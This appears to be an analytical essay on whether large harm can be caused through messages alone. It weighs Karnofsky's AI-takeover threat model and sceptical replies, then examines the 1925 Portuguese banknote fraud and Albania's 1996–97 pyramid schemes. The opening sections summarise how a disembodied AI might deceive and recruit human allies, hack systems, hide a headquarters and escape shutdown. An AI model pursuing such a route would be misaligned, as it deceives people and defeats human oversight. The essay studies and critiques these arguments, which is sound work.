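# Historical evidence on large-scale harm done through information and persuasion alone

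## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Some of the largest frauds, panics and cyberattacks on record began with people who did little more than send messages, forge documents, write code or place orders. Other people and machines carried out the physical steps, as when clerks paid out money, believers gave up their property or computers ran the code they received. These cases from the history of crime, religion, war and finance are now also relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), because most AI systems have no physical body and act by the same means, writing text, running programs and using online accounts.

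Many people think such a system could not do much harm. *Memetic Judo #2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an argument its author often hears for this view. It holds that a strong AI has few ways of affecting the physical world as long as nobody puts it inside a robot, and that it would be unlikely to turn on the humans who keep its servers and power running. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) still lists "AI Has No Body" among the objections it answers.

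### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) takes the opposite side. By "defeat" he means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He leaves aside whether they would want to. His argument requires only very many copies of an AI that can do whatever a person can do when working remotely from a computer. It does not require superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond a human's.

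He argues that these AIs could recruit human allies by deception, threats or honest promises of a share in the outcome. They could also earn money through research and trading, and break into computers. Their allies could then rent servers and buy property under their own names, so the authorities would find it hard to notice anything wrong. From such a "headquarters" the AIs could recruit more allies, build up wealth and develop weapons. He compares them to a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. We would worry about those humans, he argues, so we should worry about a large population of AIs without bodies.

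The comparison usefully separates the lack of a body from everything else that people find strange about AI. It does not show that the other planet would win. It is also alarming largely because the imagined population rivals Earth's, so a reader who doubts the numbers will be less alarmed.

Karnofsky's numbers are the best-supported part of his argument. He starts from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computation it would take to create and run a human-level AI. For a system arriving around 2036, he assumes about 10<sup>30</sup> operations to train it and about 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second to run it. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10<sup>16</sup> seconds of running time, or roughly 300 million years. The computation used to train one system could therefore run some 300 million copies for a year each, compared with a world working-age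 population of about 5 billion. The inputs are rough estimates, and he uses the calculation to set bounds, but a reader can check each step.

As evidence of break-ins, he cites a list of serious security breaches and his own impression that reasonably competent people can find holes in most systems. This is evidence that attackers get in, but it doesn't establish whether many break-ins would lead to lasting control.

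He assumes the rest. He gives reasons why AIs might manage to recruit people and make money, but does not show that anyone has built up that kind of power using only a communication line. He says little about how the AIs would coordinate, beyond suggesting in a footnote that they could open email accounts and write to each other. He calls the appendix on the safe headquarters "necessarily speculative". Some of his other examples do not answer the objection, because an AI that steers military drones or runs a robot factory has a body in every sense that matters here, and the sceptic never denied that armed machines are dangerous.

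### What the sceptic can answer

In his talk *Superintelligence* (2016), the web developer Maciej Cegłowski argued that intelligence alone would not guarantee an AI control over people. Stephen Hawking was far cleverer than his cat, but because he was paralysed, he could not make it get into its carrier if it did not want to. Cegłowski said an AI on a server would start in the same position, because it would have to talk people into doing what it wanted.

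A reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) accepts the description but disputes the conclusion. An internet connection is enough to trade shares, rent computers, telephone someone or hire staff, and an AI that needed a cat moved could pay a person to move it. People are also easier to persuade than cats, because they act on abstract ideas and can be reached by speech and text. People hire strangers online every day, so the argument holds for small tasks, but it is much weaker for large harm, where the helper may have to break the law, run a serious risk or stay loyal for months.

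*Memetic Judo #2* borrows Karl von Wendt's shorter reply that if an AI could not change the world without a body, neither could a dictator, since he cannot invade a country alone. That is true, but the dictator commands an army and a police force that already exist and obey him, whereas an AI would first have to obtain something similar.

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes this point in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. Without human cooperation, he writes, even an AI bent on power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". It would need processors, power supplies and machinery, and it could get them only if its victims helped it. Pinker adds that people who predict technological doom forget the norms and institutions that restrain technology. Rich democracies, for example, have long had the means to put a government camera in every bar and bedroom, and they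 have not done it. This is good evidence about open proposals, which voters and courts can refuse, but weaker evidence about fraud, where the institution does not know there is anything to refuse.

False beliefs also influence behaviour less than they appear to. In their chapter *Do Cultural Misbeliefs Cause Costly Behavior?* (2022), Hugo Mercier and Sacha Altay argue that most widespread false beliefs, such as rumours and conspiracy theories, are held reflectively rather than intuitively and rarely cause costly behaviour directly. An intuitive belief guides what people do, while a reflective belief is one they will assert and defend but that changes little else in their lives. Someone who believes intuitively that a bridge is about to fall will stay off it, but someone who believes it reflectively may tell friends and still drive across. Mercier and Altay also note that different cultures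 justify similar behaviour with different false beliefs, which suggests that the behaviour often comes first and the belief is used to excuse it. If so, whoever spread the belief is less responsible for the behaviour than the sequence of events implies.

Other writers emphasise defence. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) cites recent work suggesting that rigorous security engineering could keep the threat small, even from a superintelligent AI. dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, summarises a related argument by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who do not assume that a more capable AI will be more powerful. In their account, its power depends largely on the institutions and incentives around it.

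The size of the harm also matters, and the two sides often have different sizes in mind. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND describes working with an engineer and a mathematician to find out whether an AI could kill every human being. They found that this would be very hard, though not impossible. The AI would need to aim for extinction, control key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running once nobody was left to support it. These requirements are in tension, because an AI that still needs people to run its power stations would lose its electricity by killing them. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI already in control could order one part of the population to kill another, and would have plenty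 of time. But this reply assumes that the AI has already won control, which is the step in dispute.

Extinction is a very high threshold for harm. Vermeer calculates that a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive. An AI could fail to cause extinction and still cause one of the worst disasters in history, so a finding that extinction is hard gives little support to the claim that an AI without a body could do only limited damage. Conversely, evidence that someone once emptied a bank by sending messages does not prove that anyone could defeat humanity that way.

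According to The Spectator, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accept that a new superintelligence would probably need humans at first. Pinker thinks so too, but he disagrees with them about how hard it would be to get that help and how quickly other people would notice and stop it. There is little direct evidence on persuasion. The Spectator describes a 2002 experiment in which a person playing an AI locked in a box had two hours to persuade a human gatekeeper, over a chat program, to open it. At least two gatekeepers did, but it was a game, and nobody's money or life was at stake. Frauds, cults and cyberattacks provide much more evidence, from cases with real stakes.

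### The terms

An *information-only actor* is someone who contributes only messages, documents, code or orders, regardless of what others then do physically. Examples are a forger who posts a letter and a programmer who releases a destructive virus. An *intermediary* is a person, an institution such as a bank, or a machine that carries out a physical step for the actor. A human intermediary may or may not know the actor's purpose.

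A *digitally confined AI* is one that can write, run code and use online accounts but controls no robot, weapon or other body of its own. An AI that pays a courier to deliver a parcel is still confined, with the courier as its intermediary, but one that steers a robot arm is not. The boundary matters more than it did a few years ago because developers have begun to connect language models to robots. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology website, describes the connected model as the puppeteer of a robot body, and reports that long-standing doubts about speed and spatial understanding are starting to weaken with the newest systems. Hacking makes the boundary somewhat less clear. An AI whose code makes a factory's machines fail is using them as intermediaries, while one that took over a drone and flew it would have a body for as long as the flight lasted.

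### From message to harm

The path from an actor to a large harm usually has four stages: a message, an intermediary who acts on it, a spread to many more people or machines, and the harm itself.

In a hypothetical case, a man with a grudge against the only savings bank in a small town forges a letter in which the regulator orders the bank to close on Friday. He posts a picture of it in a local online group. A pensioner sees it, goes to the bank and withdraws her savings. She and the cashier who counts out the notes are both intermediaries. Passers-by join the queue. Some of them have never seen the letter, and others think it is fake but fear that their neighbours will empty the bank first. By Thursday the bank has sold loans at a loss to raise cash and is down 3 million dollars, though all the man has done is forge the letter and post it from his kitchen.

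The plan could have failed at any stage. The pensioner might have telephoned the bank and learned that the letter was false. The manager might have shown the people in the queue enough cash to persuade them to go home, or the central bank might have lent the money to cover every withdrawal. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each transition in such a chain needs its own argument, because evidence for one is not evidence for the whole chain. The sceptic can also point out that if each of the three transitions succeeded half the time, independently of the others, only one attempt in eight would end in harm.

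But a forged letter is cheap. Someone who sent one to each of a thousand towns could expect about 125 bank runs at those odds, if nobody learned from the earlier ones. In practice, the first few runs would put every other bank on its guard, and the odds would fall. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether attackers can repeat an attack faster than their targets learn to resist it.

The loss of 3 million dollars is not yet the harm the man caused. For that one needs the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without him. Suppose the bank had made bad loans and would have lost 2 million that year anyway. The letter then added 1 million. *Leverage* is the harm caused in proportion to the money, people and time the actor put in:

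leverage = (harm with the actor − harm without the actor) ÷ what the actor put in

Leverage here is a million dollars for one evening's work. Real cases are seldom this simple, because deaths and dollars can't be added into one total, and neither can hours of work and sums of money. Leverage is therefore better for comparing cases roughly than for ranking them. The counterfactual is usually the hardest part to establish, since nobody can rerun a war or a financial collapse with one person left out.

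### How far a human case counts

No historical actor fits the definition perfectly. All of them had bodies, and many acted in person by meeting partners over dinner, preaching to crowds or signing papers in front of witnesses. Some also had guards or the backing of a state. Excluding all these cases would leave almost nothing to study, but if they were all included, harm done by soldiers would be attributed to persuasion.

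The workable test is whether the harm needed the actor's own physical presence or force. If a swindler visits a banker in person but could have done the same thing by letter and telephone, the visit matters little. If a sect leader's armed guards stop members from leaving and the members die, the guards are part of the reason, even though his sermons may explain why people came. The same case can rely on persuasion alone at one stage and need presence or force at another. Government backing needs similar care, because a state can supply money and protection from arrest even when none of its soldiers take part.

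Having a body is also a weakness, because police can arrest a swindler and a preacher has to sleep. An AI avoids both limits but depends on servers that someone can switch off, which is why Karnofsky's appendix is about how an AI could escape shutdown.

Cases of mass persuasion and forgery usually become famous because they worked. Most forged letters are thrown away, and Mercier argues in *Why people are not as gullible as we think* that nearly all attempts at mass persuasion fail. A collection of well-known disasters therefore shows how much harm these methods have done at their worst, but overstates what they usually achieve.

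## The Portuguese banknote fraud of 1925

In 1925 Artur Alves Reis, a Portuguese businessman in his late twenties, obtained 580,000 banknotes from the London firm that printed money for the Bank of Portugal. He had no authority to order them and never met the head of the firm. He forged contracts and letters. Other people presented these documents, printed the notes, carried them across Europe and paid them out. Less than six months after his exposure, the army overthrew the Portuguese Republic, and some writers have blamed him for the coup.

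### The plan

Reis had forged documents before. At 20 he went to Angola, then a Portuguese colony, with an engineering diploma from an Oxford college that did not exist, and the colony's railways hired him. According to *The Portuguese Banknote Case*, a history published by the London auction house Spink, he later bought control of an Angolan railway company with postdated cheques, which he covered with the company's own cash. He went to prison for this in 1924 and studied the Bank of Portugal while there.

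The Bank was a private company with the sole right to issue notes in Portugal. *The Effects Of The 1925 Portuguese Bank Note Crisis* (Wigan, 2004) explains that the law capped the issue at twice the Bank's capital, but by 1924 the Bank had issued more than a hundred times its capital, mostly to cover government deficits. Nobody could exchange the notes for gold, so a new one cost only the printing. Reis had also read a speech in which a former prime minister revealed that the Bank sometimes had notes printed in secret and left them out of its books. No department checked for duplicate serial numbers. Only the Bank could start proceedings against people who counterfeited its notes, and anyone could buy its shares on the Lisbon stock exchange, so a forger who bought enough shares could block his own prosecution. Reis reckoned that the country could absorb 300 million escudos, about £3 million,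 without noticing.

### How the printers came to agree

Reis drew up a contract in which the government of Angola authorised him to raise a £1 million loan for the colony, in return for the right to issue Bank of Portugal notes there. A notary and three foreign consulates stamped it, which made it look official but did not verify its contents. According to San José State University, he got a sample of a senior Bank official's signature by paying off a debt that a relative owed the official, who sent a thank-you note.

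He left prison on 27 August 1924. His partners were José Bandeira, a petty crook; José's brother António, who was Portugal's minister at The Hague; Adolf Hennies, a German war profiteer and spy; and Karel Marang, a struggling Dutch businessman. Marang first tried a Dutch printer, which declined the job but gave him a letter of introduction to Waterlow and Sons in London. In December he visited the chairman, Sir William Waterlow, and showed him a note of the kind he wanted, which another firm had made. Sir William explained that Waterlow had printed the 500-escudo note with the portrait of Vasco da Gama, and that the order could go ahead if the contract named that note.

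Marang claimed to represent a Dutch syndicate that was investing in Angola. He said it needed notes identical to those used in Portugal and would print "ANGOLA" on them after delivery. He also said that only the Bank's governor and deputy governor knew of the arrangement, because there was opposition inside the Bank and because a different bank held the exclusive right to issue notes in the colonies. The last point was true, and it made the story hard to discredit, because Sir William already had an explanation if he heard from Lisbon that the plan was irregular.

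Sir William asked for the Bank's permission but let Marang deliver the request. Marang passed it to Reis, who forged the governor's reply. A London notary translated and authenticated the documents. Every answer Sir William received about the Bank's wishes therefore came through the men whose word he was trying to check. He needed a way to reach the Bank that they did not control. Fraudsters who impersonate officials by telephone still rely on victims not checking independently.

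Henry Romer, the firm's representative in Lisbon, wrote several times that he thought the scheme illegal, but Sir William dismissed his objections. Sir William also broke the secrecy rule by writing to the governor to acknowledge "your confidential letter of 23rd December". The governor had sent no such letter, so the acknowledgement should have exposed the fraud, but it never reached the Bank. Spink leaves open whether Reis was lucky or someone intercepted it. On 6 January 1925 Sir William signed a contract for 200,000 notes at a price of £1,500. Five years later the Bank's barrister told an English court that Marang's story was "so full of leaks and holes" that it was amazing, according to Papers Past's *Ex-Lord Mayor of London Sued by Bank of Portugal*.

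How much the partners knew is less clear. Wigan holds that none of them ever knew the full plan, and quotes Reis's description of Bandeira as "a blind collaborator". At his trial Reis also insisted that the others had innocently followed his instructions. But he is an unreliable witness, since he spent much of his time awaiting trial forging papers to incriminate the Bank's governor. The partners took a share of the first notes at The Hague, and Reis kept most of the rest, saying he had many bribes to pay. They may have believed they were in a corrupt deal with real officials, in which case they were knowingly dishonest but did not know they were counterfeiting. The Lisbon court gave José Bandeira the same sentence as Reis.

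### From the printers to the public

Waterlow still had the official plates from its earlier work for the Bank, so the new notes looked genuine. Reis worked out the numbering sequence from notes in circulation but made mistakes, and he held back 90,000 of the first 200,000 notes because their numbers matched no genuine series.

Marang collected the first notes in February and took them to Portugal as diplomatic luggage. In Porto, freelance currency dealers used them to buy foreign money on the black market. Other helpers paid them into suburban bank branches and withdrew genuine notes at the head offices. One bank manager grew suspicious and sent a note to the Bank of Portugal, which was the right institution to ask, but the Bank examined the note without checking its number and replied that it was perfectly good. In May, as rumours spread, the Bank assured the public that nobody had forged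 the notes.

In June Reis opened his own bank, the Banco Angola e Metrópole, and began to buy Bank of Portugal shares. In November he held 10,000 of the 45,000 voting shares he needed, by Wigan's figures, although Wigan writes that Reis came very close to buying the Bank. Marang had meanwhile ordered another 380,000 notes, and the Venezuelan minister in Lisbon helped carry and store them. Sir William finally noticed that the numbers repeated those of the Bank's own notes, but another forged letter assured him that this was intentional.

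### Discovery

On 23 November 1925 the Lisbon newspaper *O Século* began asking how the new bank could lend so much without taking deposits. It wrongly suspected a German plot to acquire Portugal's colonies. In Porto, a teller at a firm of moneychangers noticed that the firm's new notes were out of numerical order and that his employers were destroying the paperwork. In October Reis had ordered the notes shuffled to make them look less suspicious. The teller went to the Bank of Portugal, and on the weekend of 5 and 6 December a team led by its governor searched the notes in Porto until it found four pairs with matching serial numbers. Police arrested Reis aboard the ship that was bringing him back from Angola.

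The Bank could not yet tell genuine notes from fraudulent ones, so it offered to exchange every note of the design. Rumours spread, and police dealt with rioting near the main banks. By 16 December, the first deadline, the Bank had taken in 715,577 notes, although it had issued only 600,000. Experts from Waterlow had by then explained how to tell the two kinds apart, but the Bank kept honouring both until 26 December. *Notas e Moedas* (2010), Banco de Portugal's own bulletin, describes the distinguishing security features as known to both the printer and the Bank, which makes the Bank's earlier assurances look careless.

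### How much money it was

Wigan takes the number of illicit notes spent to be 200,000. At 500 escudos each, they were worth 100 million escudos, or £1,007,963 at the 1925 average rate of 99.21 escudos to the pound. This was 0.88 per cent of Portugal's nominal GDP of 11,368 million escudos that year.

Other published figures are much larger. Bull (1997) puts the illicit notes at about 16.5 per cent of all banknotes in circulation, and Wigan, in his own introduction, gives a figure of more than £3 million in counterfeit money. Most of the differences arise because some figures count the notes that Reis planned, some the notes that Waterlow printed and some the notes that people received.

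| What the figure counts | Notes | Million escudos | Pounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reis's original plan | – | 300 | 3.02 million |
| Everything Waterlow printed | 580,000 | 290 | 2.92 million at 99.21; 3.05 million at 95.08 |
| Illicit notes the Bank exchanged, by the court's count | 207,706 | 103.9 | 1.09 million at 95.08 |
| Wigan's estimate of notes spent | 200,000 | 100 | 1.01 million at 99.21 |

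The English courts used the exchange rate of December 1925, which their figures imply was about 95.08 escudos to the pound, making the whole print run worth just over £3 million. The 16.5 per cent probably also counts the whole run of 290 million escudos. Wigan gives the stock of high-powered money (cash in circulation plus bank reserves) as 1,701 million escudos in 1925 and 1,757 million in 1926, and 290 million is 17 per cent of the first and 16.5 per cent of the second. But the police seized a large part of the run before anyone could spend it, and the 100 million that Reis did spend added 5.9 per cent to the 1925 stock.

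### Who bore the loss

The Bank repaid people who had accepted the notes in good faith, so the public lost little, unlike the savers in Albania's pyramid schemes seventy years later. In 1928 the Bank sued the printer, Waterlow, in London. Waterlow admitted breaking its contract but denied that the Bank had lost much. It argued that the Bank's notes were not convertible into gold, so the Bank lost only the cost of printing when it replaced a bad note with a good one.

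The first judge awarded the Bank £569,421, which the Court of Appeal cut to £300,000. In 1932 the House of Lords decided for the Bank by three votes to two. According to Casemine's summary of the judgment, *Waterlow & Sons Ltd v. Banco de Portugal*, the majority held that a bank parts with real purchasing power when it issues a note, so its loss was the face value. With printing costs, the loss came to £1,098,822. The Bank had recovered £488,430 from the conspirators' bank, so Waterlow owed £610,392. The two dissenting judges would have awarded £8,922.

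The majority's view makes sense for the Bank, which had to honour notes for which it had received nothing. The loss to the country as a whole is less certain, because much of the fraud only moved wealth to Reis. The Economist even wrote in its obituary of him that by Keynesian principles he had done Portugal "a very good turn". On the Lords' figure, though, the loss was enormous compared with what Reis spent. The first order cost £1,500, and after that he could pay his expenses with the notes themselves. Few swindlers have got so much for so little, even allowing for travel, bribes and more than a year's work by a handful of people.

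### Did it bring down the Republic?

The Republic, founded in 1910, had gone through 45 governments and 25 uprisings by the time the army revolted on 28 May 1926. António Salazar became finance minister in 1928 and prime minister in 1932, and the dictatorship lasted until 1974. Armstrong-Fleming (2007), in *The Portuguese Banknote Case*, argues that the plot "led ultimately to the installation of the Salazar regime". The historian Douglas Wheeler disagrees, writing that the scandal shook the government of António Maria da Silva but did not bring it down, and that no major financial downturn followed. Silva took office on 17 December 1925, in the middle of the scandal, and lasted more than five months.

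Wigan looks for an effect through prices and another through confidence. If money kept changing hands at the same speed and the economy was at full employment, 5.9 per cent more money would raise prices by 5.9 per cent. Prices fell by 3.5 per cent in 1926, and on this reasoning they would have fallen by about 9 per cent without the fraud. Wigan supports the link between money and prices with a Granger test, which checks whether past values of one series improve forecasts of another. He finds that money helps to predict prices and not the reverse, but only because he uses a 2.5 per cent significance level. At the more usual 5 per cent level, each helps to predict the other.

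The timing is doubtful too. Wigan estimates that Reis had spent nearly four-fifths of the money before the summer of 1925, early enough to affect prices by the following May. But if 90,000 of the first notes were unusable, nearly half of the notes that circulated must have come from the second order, which Spink dates to July. Wigan also concedes that a general rise in prices does not explain why the army in particular revolted.

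Wigan has a better case on confidence. The conspirators began planning the coup in January 1926, a month after the fraud was exposed, and no earlier coup under the Republic had been led by such senior officers. The economy was steadier than at any time since the war, so economic misery alone does not explain the coup well. Right-wing newspapers presented the affair as proof that the regime was rotten. Wigan concludes that the scandal was a "trigger event" that made the coup more likely but was not indispensable. Elsewhere in the same paper he calls the coup unlikely without it, a much stronger claim that his evidence does not support.

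The army had reasons to revolt that predated the scandal. By 1926 a general's pay bought less than half of what it had in 1914, while the lowest-paid civil servants had lost little or nothing. Officers had already attempted coups in April and July 1925, when Reis was still a respected banker. *The slow death of the First Republic* (2002) attributes the collapse to the Democratic Party's hold on power, which left its rivals little hope of winning an election, and to officers' anger over pay and promotion. It also reports that the real promoters of the May 1926 coup were monarchists implicated in the April attempt. They would probably have tried again even if the fraud had never been exposed, since their first attempt came before the scandal.

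The scandal may have done more to help the 1926 coup succeed than to prompt it. The coups of 1925 failed, but in 1926 the government gave up with hardly a fight, and one opposition leader wrote that the ruling party had nobody left to defend it. Embarrassing headlines about the banknotes could have contributed to that lack of support, but so could sixteen years of misrule, and nobody has found a way to separate their effects.

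The link to Salazar is even weaker. He took over Portugal's finances only after two years in which the officers quarrelled among themselves, put down a revolt and rejected a League of Nations loan because they found its terms insulting. Wigan suggests that the fraud had made foreign lenders warier of Portugal, but he warns against exaggerating even this effect, because the country already had unpaid war debts and a long record of deficits.

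## Albania's pyramid schemes, 1996–1997

In 1996, Albanians put their savings into a group of fraudulent investment funds. Unlike the holders of Reis's banknotes, they could not count on a central bank to cover their losses. The first fund stopped paying on 19 November 1996. Within four months, the government had fallen, many soldiers and police had deserted, and civilians were emptying the state's armouries. About 2,000 people died in the disorder.

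The most detailed account is Christopher Jarvis's *The Rise and Fall of the Pyramid Schemes in Albania* (2000). Jarvis was an economist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which was advising Albania while the schemes were operating, so he is partly judging his own employer, but he admits that the IMF at first mistook the funds for useful lenders.

### How a Ponzi scheme works

A pyramid or Ponzi scheme is a fraud that pays earlier investors with the money of later ones. Ponzi schemes are named after Charles Ponzi, who began selling notes in Boston in December 1919 and claimed to profit from price differences in international postal coupons. He was a millionaire by the summer of 1920 and pleaded guilty to mail fraud that November.

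Suppose a fund takes 100 dollars, promises 8 per cent a month and invests nothing. If the investor withdraws her 8 dollars of interest after a month, the fund has 92 dollars and owes 100. If she leaves the interest in, the fund has 100 dollars and owes 108. Either way, it is 8 dollars short. A second investor's deposit hides the shortfall, but the fund owes the same interest on that deposit, so the shortfall grows.

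If everyone leaves their money in, the debt grows by compound interest:

debt after *n* months = first deposits × (1 + monthly rate)<sup>*n*</sup>

At 8 per cent interest a month, a fund's debt to its depositors grows to about 2.5 times its original size in a year. If all the depositors withdraw their interest, the debt grows just as fast, because the fund must pay them from new deposits, which also earn interest.

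A Ponzi scheme eventually runs out of new investors. If a fund paid 8 per cent a month and began with 1,000 investors who each put in the same sum and withdrew their interest, it would need all 3.5 million Albanians as investors after almost nine years. At 30 per cent a month, it would need them after 31 months. Real funds fail earlier, because some people never join and the operators steal. Once payments stop, investors rush to withdraw, much as they do in a bank run. Unlike a sound bank ruined by a run, a Ponzi scheme never had the assets to repay them.

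A fund could survive only if its investments earned the returns it promised. VEFA, the largest Albanian fund, owned supermarkets, restaurants, a bitumen mine and a cruise ship. To pay the promised 8 per cent a month, these businesses would have had to more than double in value every year. When administrators took over VEFA, its assets were worth perhaps 30 million dollars, against 250 million in debts and another 200 million in unpaid interest.

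### The rates of 1996

The funds' early offers were less absurd than they now look. Albanian banks lent little, so small businesses borrowed privately, and in late 1995 they paid about 6 per cent a month above inflation. A fund offering savers 4 or 5 per cent a month could plausibly have been passing on part of what it earned from such loans. Some of the large funds probably also made money by smuggling goods into Yugoslavia, which was under United Nations sanctions. Jarvis could not establish whether the funds had ever been solvent.

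The suspension of sanctions in December 1995 ended the smuggling. A month later the funds raised their rates, and they did so again before the May 1996 parliamentary elections, as new competitors appeared.

| Monthly rate | Who offered it | What a debt of 100 becomes in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5% | The large funds, until the end of 1995 | 160–180 |
| 6% | The large funds, from January 1996 | 201 |
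| 8% | The large funds, before the May elections | 252 |
| 10% | Kamberi, from July | 314 |
| 30% | Populli, from September (slightly more than 30%) | 2,330 |
| 44% | Xhafferi, in November | 8,100 |

Offering a higher interest rate brings a pyramid scheme cash immediately but makes its debts unpayable sooner. Xhafferi promised to triple deposits in three months, so for every 100 dollars it took in November, it owed 300 in February.

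By November the funds owed 1.2 billion dollars, almost half of Albania's gross domestic product (GDP). A table in the same study, based largely on later audits, puts the debt at 1.7 billion dollars, or 64 per cent of GDP. Both totals overstate what people had paid in because they include promised interest. *The Rise and Fall of Albania's Pyramid Schemes* (Jarvis 2000), a shorter article, reports that about two-thirds of the population invested. The longer study counts 1.69 million creditors, equal to 51 per cent of the population. Both figures are inexact because one person could invest in several funds and some of the money came from Albanians abroad.

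The promoters needed little to start. Maksude Kademi ran a lottery in the shoe factory where she worked before she founded the fund Sude. When Sude failed, it owed between 40 and 90 million dollars and had no assets. Xhafferi gained some glamour by sponsoring a football team and hiring the Argentine player Mario Kempes to coach it.

### Why people paid in

Albania had been a closed communist dictatorship until the start of the decade, and few people had any experience of financial markets. Three state banks held more than 90 per cent of deposits. A payment between two of them could take over 15 days, and many people preferred to keep cash at home, so for them a fund was an alternative to holding cash.

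The early payouts were also real. *10 years ago* (Nixon, 2007) collects interviews that foreign reporters did in 1996. One man had sold his flat, put 20,000 dollars into VEFA and already received 3,200 in interest. A waitress called Kristina hesitated until she saw a friend make more than £3,000, then put in her own savings. A peasant from the north slaughtered his sheep and brought the proceeds to Tirana, the capital, where he planned to live on the interest. Present-day investment scams also use small early payments to win trust.

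Mercier and Altay's argument that false beliefs rarely cause costly behaviour does not fit these investors well. A rumour about a distant conspiracy is hard to check, but these investors could see every month whether the fund had paid what it promised, and for a long time it had. The payments misled them because a Ponzi scheme pays reliably until shortly before it fails.

Some investors assumed that the money came from crime and thought this made the funds safer. Others suspected a fraud but hoped to withdraw their money before it collapsed. Artan Hoxha, the head of a business school, told UnHerd about a cousin who advised clients to spread their savings over several funds, some risky and some safe, without knowing that all of them were pyramid schemes.

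The government made the funds look respectable. The funds gave money to the ruling Democratic Party's 1996 campaign and paid for advertisements on its candidates' posters. That November, the prime minister and the speaker of parliament accepted medals marking VEFA's fifth anniversary. Newspapers and television stations ran the funds' advertising and covered them favorably.

Reis had succeeded because nobody with authority checked his story properly, but the governor of Albania's central bank saw the danger and wrote to the government about it every month from the start of 1996. A banking law passed in February seemed to let him close the funds, but the chief prosecutor decided that it did not apply to them, and the justice ministry refused to interpret it. The IMF and the World Bank warned strongly about the funds in August and September. The finance minister finally warned the public in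 October, but he distinguished "pure" pyramid schemes from companies with real investments, which implied that VEFA was sound. The government set up a committee of academics to investigate, but it never met.

Many Albanians resented the warnings. The press accused the IMF of trying to close the country's most successful firms, and VEFA's president said the IMF was not fit to clean the streets of Tirana. The last large rush of deposits came in November, after the minister's warning.

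The threat of violence also helped keep outsiders from looking at the funds' accounts. An IMF consultant who posed as an investor in 1995 soon learned that this was not safe, and one company employed what Jarvis describes as virtually a private army of guards. The guards did not make anyone invest, but the promoters relied on intimidation as well as persuasion.

### From lost savings to deaths

After Sude defaulted, new deposits stopped, and without them no fund could pay for long. VEFA and three others cut their rates to 5 per cent to look more credible, but this did not help. Kademi eventually told a crowd from her balcony, through a megaphone, that it had been "a pyramid game". In January 1997 Sude and Gjallica went bankrupt, and riots broke out in Vlora, the southern port where Gjallica was based.

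The rioters directed much of their anger at the state. Many believed that President Sali Berisha's government had protected the funds or profited from them. On 26 January the government froze the accounts of Xhafferi and Populli, which held about $250 million. Because of the freeze, depositors in those two funds later got about half of their money back, but some investors concluded that the state had destroyed a good business.

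Human Rights Watch's *World Report 1998* describes how the protests became an armed revolt. The government banned demonstrations, and police beat and detained hundreds of people. Crowds ransacked party offices and town halls across the south. In late February about a hundred secret police arrived from Tirana, and open fighting began in Vlora the next day. Insurgents elsewhere in the south overran police stations and army bases and took automatic weapons and grenades. Parliament declared a state of emergency on 2 March and authorised troops to shoot armed insurgents on sight. The ruling party handed out guns to its supporters, mainly in Tirana and the north. On 6 March Berisha withdrew the army from the south, where many conscripts had already deserted, leaving its remaining bases there open to anyone.

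Jarvis puts the number of looted weapons at almost a million. *'You Have Removed the Devil From Our Door'* (Faltas and Paes, 2003), an assessment of efforts to collect the guns, puts it at about 550,000. Global Initiative's *Unburying guns from Albania's past* gives 549,775, along with 839 million pieces of ammunition, and reports that the authorities had recovered only about 41 per cent of the guns by 2005. Even the lower figure is roughly one gun for every six people. Armed groups also stormed the prisons and freed every inmate.

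The figure of 2,000 dead is an unofficial estimate. Most of the victims died in accidents with looted firearms and grenades, according to the U.S. Department of State (1998). Others died in revenge killings, blood feuds, gang fights and attacks on the police.

The government resigned in early March, and an all-party coalition replaced it. In April an Italian-led multinational force began helping to restore order. Berisha left office after losing the June elections. Foreign accountants did not gain control of all the funds until March 1998, by which time the owners had drained much of what remained.

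### How much the promoters caused

The promoters took money they could not repay, and some stole it. Gjallica's owners withdrew at least 17 million dollars and fled to Turkey. But the promoters did not rig an election, beat demonstrators or stock the armouries. A parliamentary commission in 1998 blamed the violence on policies that had let arms pile up in the security services and on Berisha's handling of the crisis, according to *Selected Political and Human Rights Issues*. A member of the rival Socialist Party led the commission, so its criticism of Berisha calls for some caution.

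Several writers treat the frauds as little more than a trigger. Jusufi (2017), in *Albania's Transformation since 1997*, calls them "only the catalyst" and says the real causes were weak political and economic governance. Kubicek (1998), in *Albania's Collapse and Reconstruction*, points to decades of mismanagement and corruption. Albanians did have other grievances. Observers widely considered the May 1996 elections fraudulent, and Human Rights Watch describes Albania at the end of that year as a one-party state based on fear and corruption.

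Judging by the timing, however, the frauds played a larger role than the word "catalyst" implies. The disputed elections led to some violence but no general revolt, and many Albanians went on collecting interest for the next half-year. The uprising came only after the payments stopped. It was strongest in the south, where people had invested most, but hostility to Berisha, a northerner, was also strongest there, so geography doesn't show which motive mattered more.

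Without the pyramid funds, Albania would probably not have had an armed revolt in early 1997. This does not mean that the promoters caused 2,000 deaths in the way they caused the loss of savings. If the armouries had been locked, or soldiers had stayed to guard them, the same frauds might have led to burnt town halls and a change of government but far fewer deaths. The promoters had no reason to want the uprising, which ended their business, and they could not control it.

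### The effect on the economy

Jarvis concludes that the direct economic effects of the schemes "appear to have been limited". Output fell by about 7 per cent in 1997 and inflation passed 40 per cent, but he attributes most of this to the disorder, which closed factories and stopped tax collection. The economy grew by about 8 per cent in 1998.

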